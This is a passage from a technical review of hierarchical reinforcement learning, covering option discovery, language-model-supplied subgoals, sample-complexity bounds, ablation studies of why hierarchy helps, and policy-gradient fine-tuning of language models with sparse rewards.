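In 2017, Machado and colleagues turned such vectors into options, which they called eigenoptions. The pseudo-reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $e(s') - e(s)$, and the option stops where no action has a positive value. Reversing the signs of $e$ gives another eigenvector, with which the agent receives a pseudo-reward of 1 for stepping from the left room to the doorway and another 1 for stepping into the right room. A bottleneck option ends at the doorway, but this eigenoption continues into the right room. It crosses between the rooms in two steps, while a random walker needs eight on average.

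In a large environment, the whole matrix is too big to write down, so newer versions train neural networks to approximate the eigenvectors. Most training objectives assume that the agent can sample all states evenly, but it can't do this before it has explored. Current methods get around this by finding options in the region the agent already knows, using them to enlarge that region, and repeating.

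Most bottleneck and spectral methods that work from the map alone ignore the reward, so the same options can be reused when the goal moves. But this also means an option can take the agent away from the goal, for example by ending in the right room when the goal is in the left. These methods can't help at all in the ten-junction maze, because the 1,024 halfway positions have identical surroundings and any score based on the map is the same for all of them.

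### Learning options from the task's own reward

Option-critic (Bacon et al., 2017) uses no subgoals. The designer chooses only the number of options, and the agent learns the rest from the task's reward. The method therefore has decisions that last several steps and a separate policy for each option, but no intermediate reward.

An option's policy learns almost as a flat policy does, with an action becoming more probable in proportion to its value while that option is running. The new element is the gradient for the stopping rule. When the agent arrives in state $s'$ with option $o$ still running, it stops with probability $\beta$ and chooses again, or continues with probability $1-\beta$. The value of arriving there is

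$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta)\,Q(s',o) + \beta\,V(s'),$$

where $Q(s',o)$ is the value of continuing and $V(s')$ is the value of choosing again. The derivative with respect to $\beta$ is $V(s') - Q(s',o)$, so training makes stopping more likely wherever a new choice is worth more than the present option.

This rule tends to destroy the options. If the upper policy always picks the best option, $V(s')$ is the maximum of the options' values and can't be lower than $Q(s',o)$. Stopping then never lowers the expected return, and it seems to raise it whenever another option looks even slightly better. The stopping probability drifts towards 1, and each option shrinks to a single step. In the other common failure, one option becomes good enough at everything that the upper policy uses it for the whole episode. Either way the agent ends up with a flat policy, and the task's reward doesn't discourage this,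 since basic actions are enough to solve any task.

Bacon and colleagues' remedy is to penalise switching. If continuing is worth 0.70 and a new choice 0.72, the plain rule favours stopping. A switching penalty of 0.05 reduces the value of the new choice to 0.67, so the option continues. However, the designer has to choose the penalty for each environment, and Klissarov and colleagues regard a more general solution as an open problem.

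In experiments with four connected rooms, Bacon and colleagues found that learned options helped the agent adapt when the goal moved. But option-critic doesn't help the agent find its first reward. Until then, every option has the same value, and the gradients contain no information about where to go.

### The cost of choosing well

In 2019, Jinnai and colleagues studied how to choose at most $k$ options for an agent that already has a complete map, so that value iteration gets within a chosen error of the true values in the fewest sweeps. They proved that this problem is NP-hard even when actions have deterministic outcomes and the states fit in a table, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

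Choosing options is difficult because the value of each one depends on the others in the set. A shortcut between two distant regions adds little if the set already contains another shortcut between them. Related problems are also NP-hard, including choosing the options that let a random walker visit every state soonest.

These results concern finding the best set of options in the worst case, and a good set can be much easier to find. Jinnai and colleagues gave approximation algorithms with guarantees for options that start in one state and end in another. But an agent with a complete map could run value iteration on the original task, which takes polynomial time. For a single task, looking for the best options first may take more computation than solving the task without them.

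Discovering a hierarchy from experience can take more data and computation than flat learning, which Klissarov and colleagues describe as a common pitfall. They also report that researchers have not agreed on what makes a good subgoal, and that the link between scores such as betweenness and faster learning is mostly unproven. An agent can make up for the extra data and computation by reusing its options on many tasks, or avoid some of it by starting from existing knowledge. Language models are an obvious source of such knowledge because their training text describes many tasks and how people break them up.

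### Subgoals from a language model

In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) used a language model once, before training, to supply subgoals for a much smaller agent. The agent plays TextCraft, a text-only game based on Minecraft, in which it collects materials, follows recipes and gets a reward only for making the final item. The language model read 50 recorded games and wrote a Python function that divides any recorded game into stretches, each ending at a subgoal. For a birch trapdoor, the subgoals were one birch log, six planks and the trapdoor. The language model also wrote a function that checks whether the agent has reached a subgoal.

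A manager and a worker, with 11 million parameters in total, first learned to imitate the divided games. In a model of the game, the worker then practised reaching subgoals, and the manager practised choosing subgoals that led to the final item. The method therefore has all three parts of decomposition.

| Source of subgoals | Share of final items made |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 0.58 |
| Language model | 0.56 |
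| None, with a single policy | 0.28 |
| Language model, 25% of item names swapped | 0.09 |
| Language model, all item names swapped | 0.02 |

ADaPT, an agent that consults a language model throughout the game, succeeded in 52% of games with GPT-3.5 and 58% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and ADaPT would probably succeed more often with newer ones. The small agent was much faster, taking 3 seconds per game compared with 164 for ADaPT with GPT-3.5.

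The model's subgoals were almost as good as handwritten ones, and agents that used them succeeded twice as often as agents without subgoals. However, the agents learned from about half a million recorded games, all successful. A program that knew the recipes generated these games, choosing one action in ten at random. The experiment shows that subgoals helped an agent learn from successes it was given, but it didn't test whether they help an agent find its first success.

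When a quarter of the names were swapped, the agent did much worse than an agent with no subgoals. Training the manager corrects milder faults, because the manager learns to drop subgoals that the worker can't reach and keep those that lead to the final item. When Lu and colleagues replaced the manager with a fixed list of handwritten subgoals, success fell from 0.58 to 0.24. But a manager can't make up for a worker that has learned the wrong meaning for its instructions. With the swapped names, the worker reached only 29 per cent of its subgoals.

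Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, limited the damage by turning subgoals into a potential. A language model received a map of a maze and produced an ordered list of $K$ subgoals, along with a function that assigns each position to a stage $k$ from 1 to $K$. At step $t$ of an episode with a limit of $T$ steps, the potential is

$$\Phi(s,t) = -\frac{t}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{k}.$$

Halfway through a 500-step episode, with a discount factor of 0.999, the agent earns about 0.25 for moving from stage 1 to stage 2 and loses 0.0015 for staying in stage 1. Of the three parts, the method uses only intermediate rewards, because its policy is flat.

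The agent learned only from recorded attempts, 1,000 per maze, about half of them successful. In a U-shaped maze it reached the goal in 68 per cent of trials, compared with 24 per cent for the same learner without the added rewards and 47 per cent for HIQL, a two-level method that finds its own subgoals. In a larger maze the figures were 55, 17 and 38 per cent. A simpler method that imitated the recorded moves, given the same subgoals, reached the goal in 58 per cent of trials in the larger maze. With 100 trials each, the difference between 55 and 58 per cent could easily be chance, although the imitation method took longer routes.

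Dead ends in the larger maze misled two of the four language models that Gu and colleagues tried, including the one in their main experiments, but the agent still did reasonably well with all four subgoal lists. The form of the potential helps explain this. It isn't zero at the end of an episode, so Grześ's condition for leaving the task unchanged doesn't hold. However, with five stages and the same 500-step limit, running out of time gives a total of −0.61 in stage 1 and −0.12 in stage 5, while reaching the goal after 380 steps gives about 0.58. If the model wrongly puts a dead end in stage 5, the agent loses less by waiting there than at the start, but it still does better by reaching the goal. In a task with more randomness, the potential remaining at the end of an episode could change which risks are worth taking.

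In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) tested subgoals before relying on them. A language model proposed several lists of subgoals for DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained an agent on each list and kept the list with the highest average return. A list of just the key, door and goal steps beat a finer five-step list that added walking to the key and walking to the door.

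During the main training, a vision-language model, which matches images with text, identifies the current subgoal from the screen. The language model also writes a formula for measuring progress on that subgoal. Another network uses the results to predict the episode's return, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in that prediction. The vision-language model was trained on labels from handwritten rules based on the game's internal state, so the method still needs some work from a designer.

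Over four training runs on DoorKey, this agent learned faster than plain PPO and faster than a version whose rewards did not depend on the current subgoal. PPO eventually caught up, and in some cases finished about 5 per cent higher. On a longer task with two locked doors, the agent again learned faster than PPO in three runs. The other methods mostly failed there because of numerical errors, so their failures are weak evidence about the value of subgoals.

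Testing the lists guards against bad suggestions, but each list requires a training run before the main training starts. Testing also works only if some trial agents reach the goal. If none had, every list would have had a return of zero, leaving no way to choose between them.

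## What hierarchy contributes when its parts are tested separately

Hierarchical agents often learn tasks on which flat agents make no progress. If the agent sees the full state of the task, a flat policy could perform just as well, so the advantage of hierarchy must come from how the agent learns. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated the source of this advantage in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* A hierarchical agent might find the reward sooner, propagate its value to earlier states faster, or have simpler policies to learn.

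Comparing a complete hierarchy with a flat agent can't separate these explanations. Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on a simulated search-and-rescue drone. Every 30 steps the manager chose one of four handwritten goals, such as exploring an area or tracking an object, and the worker earned more reward the closer it got. The hierarchical agent found its target in 50.9 per cent of training episodes, compared with 28.7 per cent for a flat agent using the same basic algorithm. On test images the figures were 40 and 30 per cent. But the flat agent got no reward for approaching the same goals, so all three parts of decomposition changed at once. The paper also reports that the hierarchical agent needed 0.40 million training steps and the flat one 4.80 million. However, 1,000 episodes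 at the hierarchical agent's reported average of 4,253 steps would total about 4.25 million, so the apparent saving may come from how the steps were counted.

### What the proofs assume

Theorists measure learning speed by sample complexity, the amount of experience an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy within some error $\varepsilon$ of the best. In 2014, Brunskill and Li published a bound for table-based learners that depends on the number of actions and the horizon. Nachum and colleagues point out that this bound is lower with hierarchy if the manager has fewer options than there are basic actions, or makes fewer decisions per episode. Mann and Mannor analysed options in continuous states, also in 2014. Both results assume that the agent already has near-optimal options, which is rare in practice.

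*Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that shows how much depends on the list of options. If each option lasts $n$ steps, the experience the manager needs is proportional to

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal G|\,|\Omega|}{(1-\gamma^n)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$, $|\mathcal G|$ and $|\Omega|$ are the numbers of states, final goals and options. With one-step options the hierarchy needs roughly as much experience as a flat agent, a limit that *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives. At $\gamma = 0.99$, five-step options make the denominator 118 times larger, which is a big saving. But if the list contains every five-step run of four basic actions, there are 1,024 options instead of 4, and the numerator grows by a factor of 256. The manager alone then needs about twice as much experience as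 a flat agent, before the worker has learned anything.

The bounds look different when the agent has to learn the subtasks too. Imagine a building with $M$ rooms and $S$ positions in each. The agent has $A$ basic actions and $J$ subtasks, such as leaving by a particular door. Each subtask lasts $L$ steps, and the manager chooses $N$ of them per episode. Robert and colleagues proved in 2023 that a hierarchical learner needs experience of at least the order of

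$$\max\left(\frac{S A J L^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; \frac{M J N^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The left-hand term comes from learning the subtasks, and the right-hand term from learning which subtask to choose in each room. The number of rooms and the number of positions per room appear in separate terms, whereas a flat learner's bound contains their product.

Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, give a guarantee for an algorithm that learns both levels at once. If the rewards in an episode add up to at most 1, then, ignoring logarithms, the number of episodes is at most of the order of

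$$\frac{S A N^2 L^2}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for the hierarchy,} \qquad \frac{M S A N^2 L^2}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ for its flat counterpart.}$$

For a building with 100 rooms, the hierarchy's bound is 100 times smaller. This requires that all rooms work the same way and that the agent knows this, so it can use a step in one room to learn about all the others. The same assumption allows the bound to fall below the one from Robert and colleagues, who let each subtask have its own dynamics. When rewards are not sparse, the hierarchy's bound is lower only if $L^2 < M$. The hierarchy also has an easier target, since it only has to find a recursively optimal policy, as in MAXQ.

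The guarantee needs another condition, because the manager has to learn about a worker that keeps changing. Let $P^\pi$ be the distribution of places where a subtask ends under policy $\pi$, let $V^\pi$ be the value of that policy for the subtask, and let $\pi^*$ be the subtask's best policy. Jonsson and colleagues require

$$\big\lVert P^{\pi} - P^{\pi^*}\big\rVert_1 \le 2\,\big|V^{\pi} - V^{\pi^*}\big|.$$

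This condition requires a worker that is nearly optimal at a subtask to also end up in nearly the right place. Suppose a room has two exits, with pseudo-rewards of 1 and 0.99. A worker that always takes the 0.99 exit loses only 0.01, so the right-hand side is 0.02. But it ends up in a different place, so the left-hand side is 2 and the condition fails. A similar condition covers the task's own reward earned during the subtask. In all the examples known to meet both conditions, the best policy for each subtask ends in a single state with certainty, as in the taxi's Navigate subtask.

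In experiments with rooms of 3 by 3 squares, the hierarchical algorithm's stopping time grew with the square root of the number of rooms. The flat algorithm became too slow to run on a grid of 11 by 11 rooms.

*On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) had already bounded the regret, which is the reward an agent loses while it is still learning, for tasks with repeated subproblems. The bound depends on the size of one subproblem instead of the size of the whole task. However, Jonsson and colleagues note that the algorithm behind this bound doesn't learn a hierarchical policy. It needs less experience because it pools what it learns about identical parts of the task, which doesn't require a manager and a worker.

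None of these bounds separates the difficulty of finding the reward from the difficulty of learning once the agent has found it. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) separates the two for deterministic tasks with a single goal. It defines learning difficulty as the number of actions times the average length of the shortest solution, and exploration difficulty as the average of $-\log q(s)$, where $q(s)$ is the chance that randomly chosen actions lead from state $s$ to the goal.

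In the ten-junction maze, the learning difficulty from the start is $4 \times 10 = 40$, and random choices succeed once in 1,048,576 attempts. Adding two macro actions, each a fixed run of five corridors that is correct for one half of the route, lowers the learning difficulty to $6 \times 2 = 12$, and random choices then succeed about once in 36 attempts. Adding one macro action that is never right instead raises the learning difficulty to 50, and random choices succeed once in 9,765,625 attempts, about nine times less often than with no macro action.

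Li and colleagues prove more generally that skills are better suited to reducing exploration difficulty than learning difficulty, and that macro actions can increase both. Skills help least when the solutions to different states share few sequences of actions. The researchers also tested four algorithms on small puzzles, such as a 2×2 Rubik's cube, with 32 different sets of actions for each puzzle. A combination of the two difficulty measures predicted well how much experience the algorithms needed.

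### Options in a four-room grid

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) had already identified exploration as the main issue. Its agent started in the upper left of four connected rooms, 104 squares in all, and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a square in the lower right room. In earlier studies, agents that discovered options partway through training then learned faster than plain Q-learners, but they had worked out those options by replaying stored experience. Jong and colleagues gave one agent, after 20 episodes, options for reaching the four doorways, and let another agent simply replay its experience with the same number of updates. Both improved equally, so the options contributed nothing beyond the extra updates in this test.

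The agent learned more slowly with options available from the start than with plain Q-learning, even though the options followed perfect routes to the doorways. Until it finds the goal, the agent picks at random from four moves and the doorway options. Each option takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal, so the agent must then make at least five moves in a row without picking an option. Only about one in 30 sequences of five random picks contains no option, and those five moves must still go in the right direction. When the researchers disabled the options in the goal's room, the agent learned faster than with plain Q-learning.

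Options made no difference when agents started with high estimates, the remedy that Koenig and Simmons had analysed. Even an agent with an option that led straight to the goal learned no faster than one without options, because both still had to try all the worse moves often enough to find out that they were worse.

Options did help when they replaced single moves. One agent could use only options outside the goal's room and only single moves inside it. It learned quickly because it never had to learn which single moves were best in the other three rooms. To impose this restriction, though, the designers had to know where the goal was.

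### Four explanations for a robot's success

Nachum and colleagues tested neural-network agents on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. In AntMaze the robot walks to the end of a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush it pushes a block aside to reach its target, and in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze it pushes a small block to a target. Over 10 million steps, HIRO and the other hierarchical agents did well, while flat agents made hardly any progress. HIRO's subgoals here were positions relative to the robot, and its worker controlled the joints.

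Nachum and colleagues considered four possible advantages:

| | Decisions last several steps | Decisions are about positions, not joints |
|---|---|---|
| Training | rewards pass back faster | values are easier to learn |
| Exploration | the robot keeps to one course for longer | random choices lead to different places |

To examine the left-hand column, they separated two settings that are normally the same: the number of steps covered by each of the manager's updates, and the number of steps the robot pursues a subgoal while collecting experience. Cutting the first from ten steps to one seriously hurt performance in AntMaze and AntPush, but beyond one step, longer was not consistently better. Pursuing subgoals for longer tended to help in every task except AntMaze. Even when the manager set a new subgoal at every step, the robot often made clear progress, so the length of decisions can't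 explain the whole gap.

They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It took 30 per cent of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. This removed most of the need to explore, but the shadow agent still had to learn values for joint movements. If the manager's choice of positions made learning easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind.

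It did about as well as the hierarchy in three of the four tasks, provided that it learned from multi-step returns. These add up the rewards over $n$ steps before relying on the next estimate:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \;\leftarrow\; \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n Q(s_{t+n},a_{t+n}).$$

The target resembles the one for options, but the agent still chooses a basic action at every step. Three-step returns worked best but were not enough by themselves. A flat agent that used them and learned only from its own experience made no real progress.

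The exception was AntMaze, where the shadow agent did slightly worse than the hierarchy. AntMaze was also the task where the training setting mattered and subgoal duration did not, so part of the hierarchy's advantage there may come from learning.

Finally, Nachum and colleagues replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways to explore, both with three-step returns. Explore & Exploit trains one policy on the task's reward and another to reach random positions. Every few steps it picks which one controls the robot, choosing the second 20 per cent of the time. Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task's reward and switches among them at random. Both methods roughly matched the hierarchy in most tasks, including AntMaze. Explore & Exploit fell short in AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble fell short in AntPush. Keeping the same policy in control for several steps almost always worked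 better than switching at every step.

This is good evidence that exploration explains most of the advantage in these tasks. However, the alternatives are flat only in the sense that no policy directs another. Explore & Exploit has no manager that learns which subgoals help with the task, but it still has separate policies and a pseudo-reward for reaching positions. It did much worse when its two policies shared a network. Nachum and colleagues didn't test whether skills transfer to new tasks.

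Later results on Montezuma's Revenge also favour exploration. Two methods without a manager scored far above h-DQN's 400 or so points, though with far more training. Random network distillation (2018) gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar screens. It trains one network to predict the output of another with random, fixed weights, and the bonus is larger where the prediction is poor. Go-Explore (2019) keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Returning works much like remembering the first half of the ten-junction maze, although the first version of Go-Explore returned by loading a saved copy of the game. Li and colleagues add that the 2020 agent that surpassed human-level scores on all the Atari games used no skills.

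### Gains without better exploration

Other experiments found gains that exploration can't explain. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (De Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) used small grids and value tables, so that no agent could generalise from one state to another. Like HAC, the agent treats each state it reaches as a subgoal that a higher level could have set a few steps earlier. If subgoals can lie up to four steps ahead, reaching one new state updates the estimates for the four states before it, whatever actions the agent took in between.

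Agents with one to four levels each ran 200 times on each grid. More levels nearly always improved average performance, but often delayed the first success. In a 20-by-20 grid with three-step updates, a flat agent took 3,064 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, an agent with two levels took 5,176, and one with three took 8,010. The top level was still choosing subgoals at random when the lower levels had already become good at reaching familiar places, so the agent kept returning to those places, much as Jong's agent did to the doorways.

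To remove this effect, de Vries and colleagues trained the hierarchical agents on experience from a flat policy and adjusted the agents so that they all passed rewards back equally far. Hierarchy still helped, which is evidence that credit assignment is a separate benefit. But flat agents that passed rewards back as far as possible were often competitive, especially in the smaller grids. The hierarchical method also stores values at every level for every state as a possible goal, which would take too much memory in a large task.

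Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, ruled out exploration as a factor on a much larger scale. Their agents learned from fixed datasets of up to a billion steps and collected no experience of their own. Scripted robots produced the data by moving objects, pressing buttons and wandering through mazes at random. The agents then had to rearrange eight cubes, solve two button puzzles with a robot arm, or steer a humanoid through a giant maze. Park and colleagues checked that data from the same scripts was good enough for near-perfect performance on versions with fewer objects.

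None of the four standard flat methods could solve all the tasks with a billion steps of data, and all four failed completely with eight cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem. Park and colleagues attribute the failures to the horizon, which they say causes separate difficulties for values and for policies.

An experiment on a simulated combination lock showed the difficulty of learning values over many steps. The lock was a row of up to 4,096 states with two possible actions in each. The correct action moved the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sent it back to the start. The training data covered the lock evenly, so the agent didn't need to explore. One-step Q-learning has to carry value through as many as 4,096 estimates, each with its own error, while 64-step returns need only 64. As the lock got longer, the one-step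 learner's performance fell faster. Its estimates fitted their training targets about as well as the 64-step learner's did but were much further from the true values, which suggests that small errors had added up from state to state.

A policy can have trouble with a long horizon even if its value estimates are perfect. The best next move towards a distant goal may depend on the layout of the whole maze, while the best move towards a nearby subgoal depends mostly on what is close. Park and colleagues tested this with agents that only imitated the data. Splitting the policy into a manager that predicts a subgoal and a worker that predicts the next action improved results considerably on some tasks. On the task with eight cubes, it was hard to get any success without the split.

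Multi-step returns alone, which use none of the three parts of decomposition, greatly improved a flat agent on many tasks, consistent with what Nachum and colleagues had found. But the gain from splitting the policy conflicts with Nachum's finding that a manager and a worker add almost nothing once the agent has good experience. Task length may explain the difference, because Park and colleagues chose the hardest versions available, while a flat policy may have been simple enough to learn in Nachum's Ant tasks.

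SHARSA, the paper's own method, shortens both horizons. The manager proposes several subgoals by imitating the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value, and the worker imitates the actions that lead there. SHARSA uses longer decisions and separate policies, but gives the worker no pseudo-reward. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. They work best if short stretches of the recorded behaviour are already close to optimal, and neither mastered all four tasks even with a billion steps.

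## What changes when the learner is a pretrained language model

The robots and game players described so far began with untrained networks, whereas a language model can already write sensible text when fine-tuning begins.

Each action has a fixed and known effect, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. A developer can therefore return to any point in an answer and let the model continue from there as often as needed, which is rarely possible with a robot. Lambert points out that in standard preference training, the answer doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a fixed dataset.

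The reward model also gives every finished answer a graded score. Suppose the ten-junction maze gave a tenth of a point for each correct turn, instead of 1 point only for a perfect route, and still gave the whole reward after the tenth choice. The correct corridor at the first junction would then have an advantage of 0.075 instead of three millionths, because a correct first turn would raise the final score whatever the agent did later. The agent could learn from its first few attempts even if none of them reached the exit.

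The model's existing ability matters at least as much. An agent that picks corridors at random gets the whole route right once in a million attempts. One that already picks the right corridor 63 per cent of the time at each junction succeeds in about 1 per cent of attempts, and one that does so 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 35 per cent.

### The whole answer as one action

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that these differences make much of PPO unnecessary for preference training. PPO's value network reduces noise in the gradient estimates but adds errors of its own. Because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, they expected the noise to be modest and the added errors to outweigh the benefit of reducing it. The value network also estimates the value of unfinished answers, which the reward model never scores.

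They therefore treated the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. A problem with one decision per episode is called a bandit problem, and REINFORCE solves it with the update

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score minus the drift penalty and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The gradient is the same sum over tokens that REINFORCE uses when each token is an action, and the model still writes one token at a time. In practice, every token gets the same credit, and the developer no longer needs the value network, one of up to four models that PPO keeps in memory.

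Treating a complete answer as a single action takes temporal abstraction to its limit, with no intermediate reward for quality and no second policy. This doesn't shorten the search, because the action space contains every possible answer. The approach relies on the pretrained model already writing good answers fairly often.

A better baseline comes from writing several answers to the same prompt. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

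$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

If four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and each is compared with the mean reward of the other three, their advantages are 0.4, 0, −0.13 and −0.27. GRPO's advantages are proportional to these within each group of answers.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained two models, Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion), to summarise posts or hold helpful and harmless conversations. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

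| Method | One action is | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | an answer | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | an answer | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, average baseline | an answer | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient, learned baseline | a token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | a token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
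| DPO | – | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The two middle rows, which differ mainly in how they define an action, are the fairest test of the argument. Treating the answer as one action did not lower the result and may have raised it by a point or two. PPO's lower results have other causes. In a separate test, the reward fell steadily as PPO relied more on its value network. Removing PPO's limit on the size of updates did not hurt performance, since the limit applied less than 5 per cent of the time. PPO's result of 32.0 with Llama probably reflects a run that went wrong, because that model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 to 61 for the other policy-gradient methods in the table.

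Ahmadian and colleagues found that developers don't need to assign credit token by token when each short answer gets one graded score. All the answers were short and GPT-4 was the judge, so the experiment doesn't show what people would prefer or what happens over thousands of tokens. It also didn't test intermediate rewards.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since found more ways to do without a value network. *ARCA* (2026) reviews several, including ReMax and VinePPO. ReMax uses the score of the model's greedy answer as its baseline, where "greedy" means taking the most likely token at each step. VinePPO's developers found that ordinary value networks predict poorly on reasoning tasks. They instead had the model finish an answer several times from an intermediate point and averaged the results. This is possible because a developer can restart the text from any point.

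*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that a score for the whole response gives unbiased estimates even if the true rewards are unknown and belong to individual tokens. But an unbiased estimate is correct only on average. REINFORCE's estimate is also unbiased in the maze, yet the agent still needs about a million attempts to find the exit. Some researchers still treat each token as an action, as in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which presents the token-level and response-level views as equally legitimate descriptions of the same problem.

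In the newest comparison, value networks helped mainly when each update used few samples. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with only 4 or 16 answers per update, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. With 1,024 or more, GRPO tied with PPO or beat it. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO caught up and used 18 to 29 per cent less computing time. The value networks in these experiments also received information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers, so a developer without that information may gain less from PPO.

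### When the reward becomes sparse again

Mathematics and programming tasks often have no graded score, only a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes $G$ answers, the probability of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With a success rate of 1 per cent and groups of 16 answers, about 85 per cent of groups contain no success ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$) and so give no signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this formula to explain the filter in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops groups with no signal from the update and samples more. The model still has to write the dropped groups, so at this success rate it writes about 108 answers for each useful group of 16.

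A poor prompt can easily make rewards sparse for a pretrained language model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model answered in the right format 62.6 per cent of the time but correctly only 0.08 per cent of the time. If its attempts had been sampled in groups of eight, 99.4 per cent of groups would have contained no correct answer, and only about 40 of the 6,400 groups in a 200-step training run would have provided any signal. With three examples in the prompt, the success rate rose to 18.3 per cent and 80 per cent of groups had a signal. This improvement required no subgoals or intermediate rewards, because the model could already solve many more problems than it did with the first prompt.

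Training can also make rewards sparse when they weren't at first. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a model that succeeded only 2 per cent of the time after 5.8 passes of supervised training and then 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At that rate, 85 per cent of groups of eight give no signal. By the formula above, more than half of such groups give no signal once the success rate falls below about 8 per cent.

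An average success rate can hide how many groups have no signal. If a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half, its average is 50 per cent. The formula at $p = 0.5$ then predicts that fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight have no signal, when in fact all of them have none. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that such differences between problems can only raise the share of groups with no signal, and reports that the share was 69 per cent in 800 logged groups of four.

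The same paper tests a remedy that compares each reward with a fixed reference instead of the group's average. When every answer in a group fails, training then makes those answers less likely and others, including correct ones, more likely. With groups of four, the remedy reached 73.8 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 28.4 per cent for a GRPO variant. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, at 85.8 per cent compared with 81.7. In the ten-junction maze the remedy would hardly help, because a failure rules out just one route in a million. In the experiments, too, it helped most with models that were moderately weak but above a minimum level of ability.

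*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems for which no answer in the group was correct and a model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that such groups cause poor performance, since a weaker model will fail on more problems anyway.

### When recorded outcomes are enough

Silent groups show that a particular algorithm can fail to learn from final scores, but not whether those scores contain less information than scores for each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) addresses this question for an agent that learns from recorded attempts. Outcome data includes the total reward for each attempt, while process data includes the reward for every step.

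Their answer depends on coverage. Write $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $d_t^{\text{data}}(s,a)$ for the same probability in the recorded data. The coverage ratio is

$$C = \max_{t,s,a} \frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)}{d_t^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the state in the ten-junction maze is just the junction number, and the data come from an agent that chose corridors at random. A policy that always takes a particular corridor chooses it with probability 1, compared with 1/4 in the data, so $C = 4$. For complete routes, the same ratio would be $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576.

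To turn outcome data into process data, the learner looks for a reward function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big(\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) - R\Big)^2.$$

Jia and colleagues assume that the total reward is a sum of step rewards, lies between 0 and 1, and comes from one of $M$ candidate functions. With $n$ recorded attempts, the error in the estimated value of a policy is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

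$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

On the order of $T^3 C \log(M/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$. The number needed with process data also grows with $C/\varepsilon^2$, so learning from outcome data requires more attempts by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon.

$C$ appears here instead of the ratio for complete routes, which is surprising because the fitted reward could be too high at one step and too low at another, and the errors would cancel in the total. The proof rules this out using states that many attempts reach by different routes. What happens after such a state doesn't depend on the route, so if the error up to that state varied between routes, the error in the total would vary too, and the function would fit the data badly.

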